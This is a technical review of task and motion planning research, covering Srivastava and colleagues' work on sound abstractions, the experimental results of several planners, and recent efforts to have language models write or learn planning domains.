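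The authors tested the system in simulation with a PR2 robot and a limit of 600 seconds per problem. In the hardest task, the robot had to retrieve an object from a crowded table. It could grasp objects only from the side, and no space was set aside for the ones it moved. In another task, it set a dinner table and could use a tray. In a third, it had to take an object out of a drawer that another object kept from opening fully.

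| Task | Random problems | Solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, 15 objects | 100 | 100% | 32 |
| Crowded table, 20 objects | 100 | 94% | 57 |
| Crowded table, 25 objects | 100 | 90% | 69 |
| Crowded table, 30 objects | 100 | 84% | 77 |
| Crowded table, 35 objects | 100 | 67% | 71 |
| Crowded table, 40 objects | 100 | 63% | 68 |
| Dinner table, 2 objects | 10 | 100% | 63 |
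| Dinner table, 4 objects | 10 | 100% | 133 |
| Dinner table, 6 objects | 10 | 100% | 209 |
| Drawer, moving the obstacle optional | 10 | 100% | 34 |
| Drawer, moving the obstacle necessary | 10 | 100% | 185 |

The average times must leave out the failures, because with 40 objects, the 37 failures at 600 seconds each would alone bring the average above 220 seconds. The harder problems may therefore have taken longer, even though the times for the crowded table are flat.

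Srivastava, Fang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the system finds a solution if the available poses allow one. The goal must be reachable from every state the robot can get into, every call to the motion planner must end, and actions may change geometric facts only in ways that help, for example by removing an obstruction but never creating one. Each failure then adds a missing fact, and the process ends because there are only finitely many to add.

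The crowded table violates the last condition, as the authors say, because an object that the robot puts down can block another. Almost any physical version of blocks world violates it too. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for the central problem of the 2016 paper, and the case for the method there rests on the success rates. These show that the loop can work on problems of some size, but not how much the feedback contributes, since the authors did not run another planner on the same problems or test their own without feedback.

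### Other ways to combine task and motion planning

A failed search for a path doesn't prove that no path exists. Dantam, Kingston and colleagues designed the planner in *Incremental Task and Motion Planning* (2016) around this difficulty. It uses an SMT solver for the abstract part. When the motion planner runs out of time on an action, the system adds a constraint that makes the solver look for a different plan. Once no plans of the current length remain, it removes these constraints, allows one more step and gives the motion planner more time, so it eventually retries every rejected action. They prove the basic method probabilistically complete, and they put the 2014 system among those that "set aside the general challenge" of such a guarantee. This is fair for the general case, though the 2014 paper contains a probabilistic version of its theorem under the same restrictive conditions.

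Planning can be much faster when each failure rules out more than the exact plan that failed. Dantam, Kingston and colleagues (2018), in *An Incremental Constraint-Based Framework for Task and Motion Planning*, compared three constraints on problems where other objects blocked the grasp. The first ruled out only the failed plan, and became too slow with more than two blocking objects. The second ruled out the failed action whenever the same abstract state recurred, and handled up to three. The third ruled out the action whenever the objects the arm had hit were in the same places, regardless of where everything else was. With this constraint, motion planning time grew less than exponentially with the number of blocking objects. This supports step 4 of the loop, where the planner needs the reason for a failure and not just the fact that one occurred. However, the robot in these tests could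 place objects only at points on a fixed grid, and retrying cannot find a solution that needs a point in between.

Ferrer-Mestres, Francès and Geffner (2017), in *Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning*, avoid the loop. Like the 2015 planner with state constraints, theirs uses a language more expressive than STRIPS, in this case Functional STRIPS with added constraints that forbid overlaps. Before planning, the system samples positions for the robot's base and arm, computes paths between them, and records which paths would hit an object at which positions. During planning, it only looks up these results. Every plan it finds is executable in its geometric model, and with enough samples it covers every plan a robot could carry out.

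The preparation took 5 minutes for one table and 13 for three, and its results can be used for any number of objects. With a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory, the planner solved 12 of 15 problems with one table and 19 of 20 with three. The problems with one table were harder because the objects filled nearly all the space. The longest plan, for 40 objects on three tables, had 220 steps and took 102 seconds to find.

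This result narrows the complaint about expressiveness. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues agree that PDDL has no compact way to forbid physical overlaps. But their model is still classical, with finitely many states and deterministic actions, and it needs no angelic operator because choosing a path is an explicit action. It also avoids the 10¹¹ facts by recording collisions relative to the robot's base. In the three-table setting, the 268 arm paths and 3,379 relative object positions give at most about 900,000 pairs for each of two lookup tables. The saving depends on the simplifying assumptions that all objects have the same symmetrical shape, all tables have the same height, and the moving base never hits an object that the robot can move.

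Thomason and Knepper, in *A Unified Sampling-Based Approach to Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, go further and replace the two separate planners with a single motion planner. It searches a space whose points combine the robot's position, the objects' positions and the symbolic facts. In tests with up to eight objects to move, planning time grew exponentially with the number of objects, and the planner could not solve the full version of a standard kitchen problem in reasonable time.

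Recent systems mostly keep the two levels but differ in what information passes between them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes methods such as PDDLStream, which link the symbolic search to procedures that generate and test grasps, poses and motions. The planner may have to revisit an earlier choice when a later motion fails. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes the PDDL problem for a two-armed robot. When motion planning fails, the system sends the model a report, and the model adds a fact such as CanNotReach for a particular arm, object and place. Such a fact closely resembles "b2 obstructs b1", but there is a new risk that the model may misread the report, and a false CanNotReach would hide a workable plan. *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and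 Motion Planning* (2025) instead has such a model infer constraints from an example scene before planning begins.

*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) tests what happens when the symbolic description omits a condition. A robot had to look at the coloured side of a block, which it could do only after grasping the block. The researchers deleted the grasping requirement from the symbolic description, so most candidate plans skipped the grasp. The motion optimiser eliminated those plans by giving them infinite cost, and with enough iterations the system found a solution as good as with the requirement in place. The authors conclude that putting such geometric knowledge into the symbolic model generally speeds up the search, but is not always possible or convenient.

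## What does the paper imply for trusting the models agents act on?

In the 2018 position paper *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions*, Srivastava applied the 2016 results to safety. An agent that accepts high-level commands needs a model to judge in advance whether a course of action would succeed and be safe. The alternative is trial and error, which Srivastava rejects for the jobs where robots would be most valuable. A bomb-disposal robot that learned this way would soon be destroyed, and a household assistant could harm a person in insulin shock by experimenting to find the right medicine.

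The model must also be abstract, because extra detail increases both the number of options at each step and the number of steps to plan. But common abstractions, including the standard blocks world, are unsound. A plan made with an unsound model may break any number of constraints the model leaves out. Srivastava believes this risk "effectively prohibits the safe deployment of general purpose AI agents".

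The argument targets a common approach in which a planner finds a strategy in an abstract model and a motion planner or controller then carries out each action. This approach relies on actions having the effects the model predicts, which in turn requires the abstraction to be Markovian. A Markovian model has to include enough properties to make the past irrelevant, but abstraction removes properties, so there is no reason to expect an abstract model to be Markovian.

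Srivastava summarises the research in three findings:

- Abstraction can produce a Markovian model, but the conditions for this "appear to be rare".
- In many cases, a planner could have resolved the imprecision while planning if the model had recorded it. Existing languages cannot distinguish imprecision due to abstraction from real chance in the environment.
- If the model does record the imprecision, solvers working at different levels of detail can fill in what is missing and produce executable behaviour.

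The third finding relies on the 2014 robot system. Srivastava calls that system competitive, although its tests did not include a rival planner.

### Does an unsound model make a robot unsafe?

The position paper's evidence consists of examples from robotics. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto cite five papers to show that planners which do well on the standard blocks world produce poor and unsafe solutions for real robot arms, even with perfect sensors and no stacking. They give no accident rate and don't count how often an unsound model led to a collision.

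The inference from unsound to unsafe also holds only if nothing catches a bad plan before the robot executes it. In the recipe above, a motion planner looks for a collision-free path for each action. If it finds none, the robot can stop. The unsound model then delays the robot, or leaves it without a solution if the system gives up, but it does not cause a collision. The 2014 system worked this way.

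Such a check has to cover the whole plan before the robot starts moving. A robot that works out each movement just before making it may do something irreversible before it finds that the next step is impossible. The check also depends on its own model. If that model includes the shape of every glass but not how fragile the glasses are, the motion planner will approve a grasp that breaks one. The argument therefore supports checking the whole plan against a sufficiently detailed model, but it does not show that planning with an unsound abstraction is dangerous in itself.

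### Treating missing detail as chance

Planners can already handle uncertain outcomes, usually with a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the probability of each result of each action, and a reward or cost. But an MDP that covered every way an action could fail would have too many possible results to list, as with the broken dishes in the dishwasher example. The position paper makes the same point about blocks world, where the arm might knock over any subset of the movable objects whenever it moves. With 20 objects, there are 2²⁰ subsets, or more than a million.

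Srivastava adds that such a model would rule out solutions that a more accurate model allows. In a simple version of the dishwasher problem, a spatula blocks the plate in 30 percent of cases, so the model gives every pickup a 70 percent chance of success. Moving the spatula first would actually guarantee the pickup, but it makes no difference in the model, where no fixed number of steps can guarantee success. The model also gives three attempts in a row a 97.3 percent chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one success, even though a spatula that blocks the first attempt will block the other two as well.

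The right probability is also hard to find. *An Anytime Algorithm for Task and Motion MDPs* (Srivastava, Desai and colleagues, 2018) points out that the true probabilities in an abstract MDP depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A robot that always removes the utensils first will rarely find a plate blocked, so a failure rate measured under that policy would be wrong for a robot that starts with the plates.

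In the 2015 version, Srivastava and colleagues still leave room for probability. They suggest either giving each abstract action a range of probabilities, an idea from an earlier framework called DRIPS, or averaging over the dropped variables. A range avoids false precision, but a planner can rely only on its lower end, which is zero for a plate that may be completely blocked.

### The aircraft-inspection planner

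The planner that Srivastava, Desai and colleagues built uses probabilities for real uncertainty and a separate mark for detail lost to abstraction. In their test problem, a drone inspects an aircraft in a hangar for faults. In their example of an inspection action, the drone locates a fault with probability 0.8. Each flight also drains the battery by an amount that depends on the path. The abstract model omits paths, so it marks the battery effects as undetermined and gives them no probabilities.

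The abstract state does not show whether the drone has enough charge for another flight, because that depends on the paths it has already flown. The planner starts from the optimistic assumption that flights use no charge, and corrects it as follows:

1. An MDP solver produces a policy in the form of a tree, with a branch for each possible outcome.
2. The system picks one route through the tree and looks for a flight path for each action on it.
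3. If it fails, for example because the battery would run out, it makes a random choice between two responses. It either reports the reason to the MDP solver, which makes a new plan from that point, or goes back one action and tries a different path.
4. It repeats this until enough of the tree has flight paths.

The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so the order in which the system works through them matters. It starts with the route that has the highest ratio of probability to estimated computing time. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto prove a bound that applies whenever the system has just finished a route, provided that the estimates are accurate and the computing times stay constant. If opt(*t*) is the greatest total probability that any order could have covered by time *t*, the probability not yet covered is at most 1 − opt(*t*)/2. The bound is looser than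 necessary, because under these conditions the system has already covered as much probability as any order could. In practice, the computing times change because routes share their early steps, and the system can only estimate them.

The authors tested the planner in simulation with ten decisions, two faulty parts, and failure rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent. At 5 percent, the planner took less than 10 seconds, a tenth of the full computation, to find a policy that missed only the least likely 10 percent of outcomes. At 20 percent, its policy still missed about 20 percent of outcomes after 40 percent of the computation. They suggest that a robot could start work with an incomplete policy if it can retreat to a safe state when something unplanned happens. The accuracy of the risk estimate depends on the probabilities in the model, which the authors chose.

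Shah, Kala Vasudevan and colleagues (2019), in *Anytime Integrated Task and Motion Policies for Stochastic Environments*, developed the method further. They cite the 2016 paper and the 2014 system in support of the claim that marking undetermined effects makes the abstract model sound. They tested seven problems, five of them also on physical robots. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Solved | Average time (s) | Time limit (s) |
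|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one can out of 15, some of them easy to crush | 95% | 1,094 | 2,400 |
| The same with 20 cans | 79% | 1,145 | 2,400 |
| The same with 25 cans | 74% | 1,393 | 2,400 |
| Aircraft inspection | 100% | 1,457 | 2,400 |
| Pick up one of 20 dominoes; three on each side may topple | 100% | 591 | 2,400 |
| Build a 12-level tower of planks | 100% | 1,900 | 4,000 |

In all the test domains, the planner covered about 80 percent of the likely executions in about 30 percent of the computing time. Planning for every outcome appears to be slow. The 2014 system took 32 seconds on average for a crowded table with 15 objects and no chance events, though the two tests differ in other ways too. Shah and colleagues also prove that their algorithm is probabilistically complete. The proof requires the algorithm to occasionally replace an action at random, but they switched this step off in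 the experiments.

### Models written by machines

People no longer write all domain descriptions by hand. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tested whether GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, could abstract a planning domain. GPT-4o received a detailed PDDL domain and problem, a short description, and the purpose of the abstraction in English. It had to return an abstract domain and problem. In one example, it had to combine entering a username and entering a password into a single login action.

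The researchers ran each of 35 examples five times. A program called VAL checked the syntax, and the planner Fast Downward looked for a plan. Human experts then compared each result with a sound abstraction that an engineer had prepared. They gave one score for making the necessary changes and another for leaving everything else alone. The table shows the range of average scores for the necessary changes:

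| Task | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a parameter, such as the view from a hotel room | 10 | 97–100% |
| Merge alternative actions (with a worked example in the prompt) | 8 | 87–100% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | 11 | 48–100% |
| Merge alternative sequences | 6 | 44–70% |

GPT-4o did best at dropping parameters, which is one of the operations that can make a correct model incorrect. A high score means it removed what the experts wanted removed, in domains where they already had a sound abstraction. Nobody formally verified that GPT-4o's abstractions were sound, and the researchers did not ask it for the refinement mapping needed to do so. With a mapping, a program should be able to check soundness, because these problems have finitely many objects and a fully specified starting state. Much stronger language models have come out since, so the scores are weak evidence of current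 ability, but better scores on the same test would still not prove soundness.

More recent work has the same difficulty. *PDDL-ART* (2026) describes a system that writes PDDL from demonstrations of a robot task. A parser checks the syntax, and Fast Downward identifies problems that have no plan or whose goal is already true at the start. A last check compares the plan with the intended task, but the authors treat it as a proxy because formally verifying that the PDDL and the demonstration encode the same task is "a challenging problem". The standard blocks-world description would pass the syntax and planning checks, since it is well formed and produces plans.

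PDDL written by language models can have correct syntax without even matching the intended task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of it is valid in form, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent was correct in meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. These figures, too, are a poor guide to current models.

### Models learned from experience

A robot can also learn a model from its own successes and failures. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that has several skills but no predicates. If a skill succeeds once and fails once when the robot's model predicts success both times, the system shows both cases to GPT-5, which proposes a new predicate to tell them apart. The system keeps the predicate only if it scores well enough on all the recorded attempts. In principle, this could supply the predicate that blocks world lacks, because trying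 the same skill on a blocked block and a free one would produce such a pair.

Yang and colleagues call a model correct if it predicts exactly when each skill succeeds and what happens when it does. They prove that a correct model is sound, meaning that every abstract plan correctly predicts the outcome, and complete, meaning that every feasible plan has an abstract counterpart. They also prove that the learned model fits every recorded attempt once the system has resolved all the conflicts, and that its average error tends to zero as the robot gathers more data. The second result assumes that GPT-5 judges every predicate correctly and that there are finitely many candidate models. Their definition of soundness excludes plans in which several rules apply to the same step and predict different results. This leaves an important case out of the guarantee, because abstractions can be non-Markovian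 only if some action has several abstract results.

Srivastava, Russell and Pinto tested the system in a simulated kitchen with 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 impossible ones. A sound model should produce no plan for an impossible problem.

| Source of the model | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
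| SkillWrapper, trying skills at random | 4% | 0% | 100% |

As the last row shows, even a model that finds almost no plans gets a perfect score on the soundness test. The test is informative only if the model also solves many of the possible problems.

Srivastava's research group also uses learned models to describe what another AI system can do. The method in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) queries an agent whose inner workings are hidden and builds a probabilistic planning model of the agent's abilities in a vocabulary that users already understand. Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, apply the idea to systems such as foundation models. They use a sampling-based search to design test tasks, discard candidate models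 that do not fit the results, and prove that the learned models are sound and complete and that learning converges. The choice of vocabulary still matters, because a model with no word for a spatula being in the way can at best record that the robot sometimes fails to pick up a plate.

In *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, Srivastava (2021) gives a reason for building such models. An AI system should be easy for its operators to use safely, and if many non-experts will use it, it should also be easy for them to learn how. These principles are meant to apply to any design, so they place no requirements on the system's internal model. Srivastava instead proposes that every system should have an interface through which outsiders can connect it to a simulator, give it instructions and work out its limits. Srivastava does not cite the 2016 paper, but the same problem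 can arise in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the spatula, the evaluators may conclude that the robot can always reach the plate.

### Which agents the results cover

The 2016 theorems concern agents that plan over an explicit symbolic model. In the position paper, Srivastava also includes simulators and learned models, writing that such errors "can arise with all forms of abstraction". The Markovian condition makes sense for any model that groups concrete states and predicts from the current group alone. But the theorems don't cover predictions implicit in a neural network, where nobody has specified the abstract states.

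A network that receives a record of past actions can use it along with the current abstract state to make predictions. In the gripper example, it could predict that the place action will move the block because a pickup has just happened. Only testing can show whether a particular network does this reliably. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-5 turns PDDL domains into English manuals, and the tested agents must plan from these manuals. Comparing the agents' claims with the original PDDL can show that an agent has misunderstood the rules, but not that the PDDL itself omits a condition that matters in the real world.
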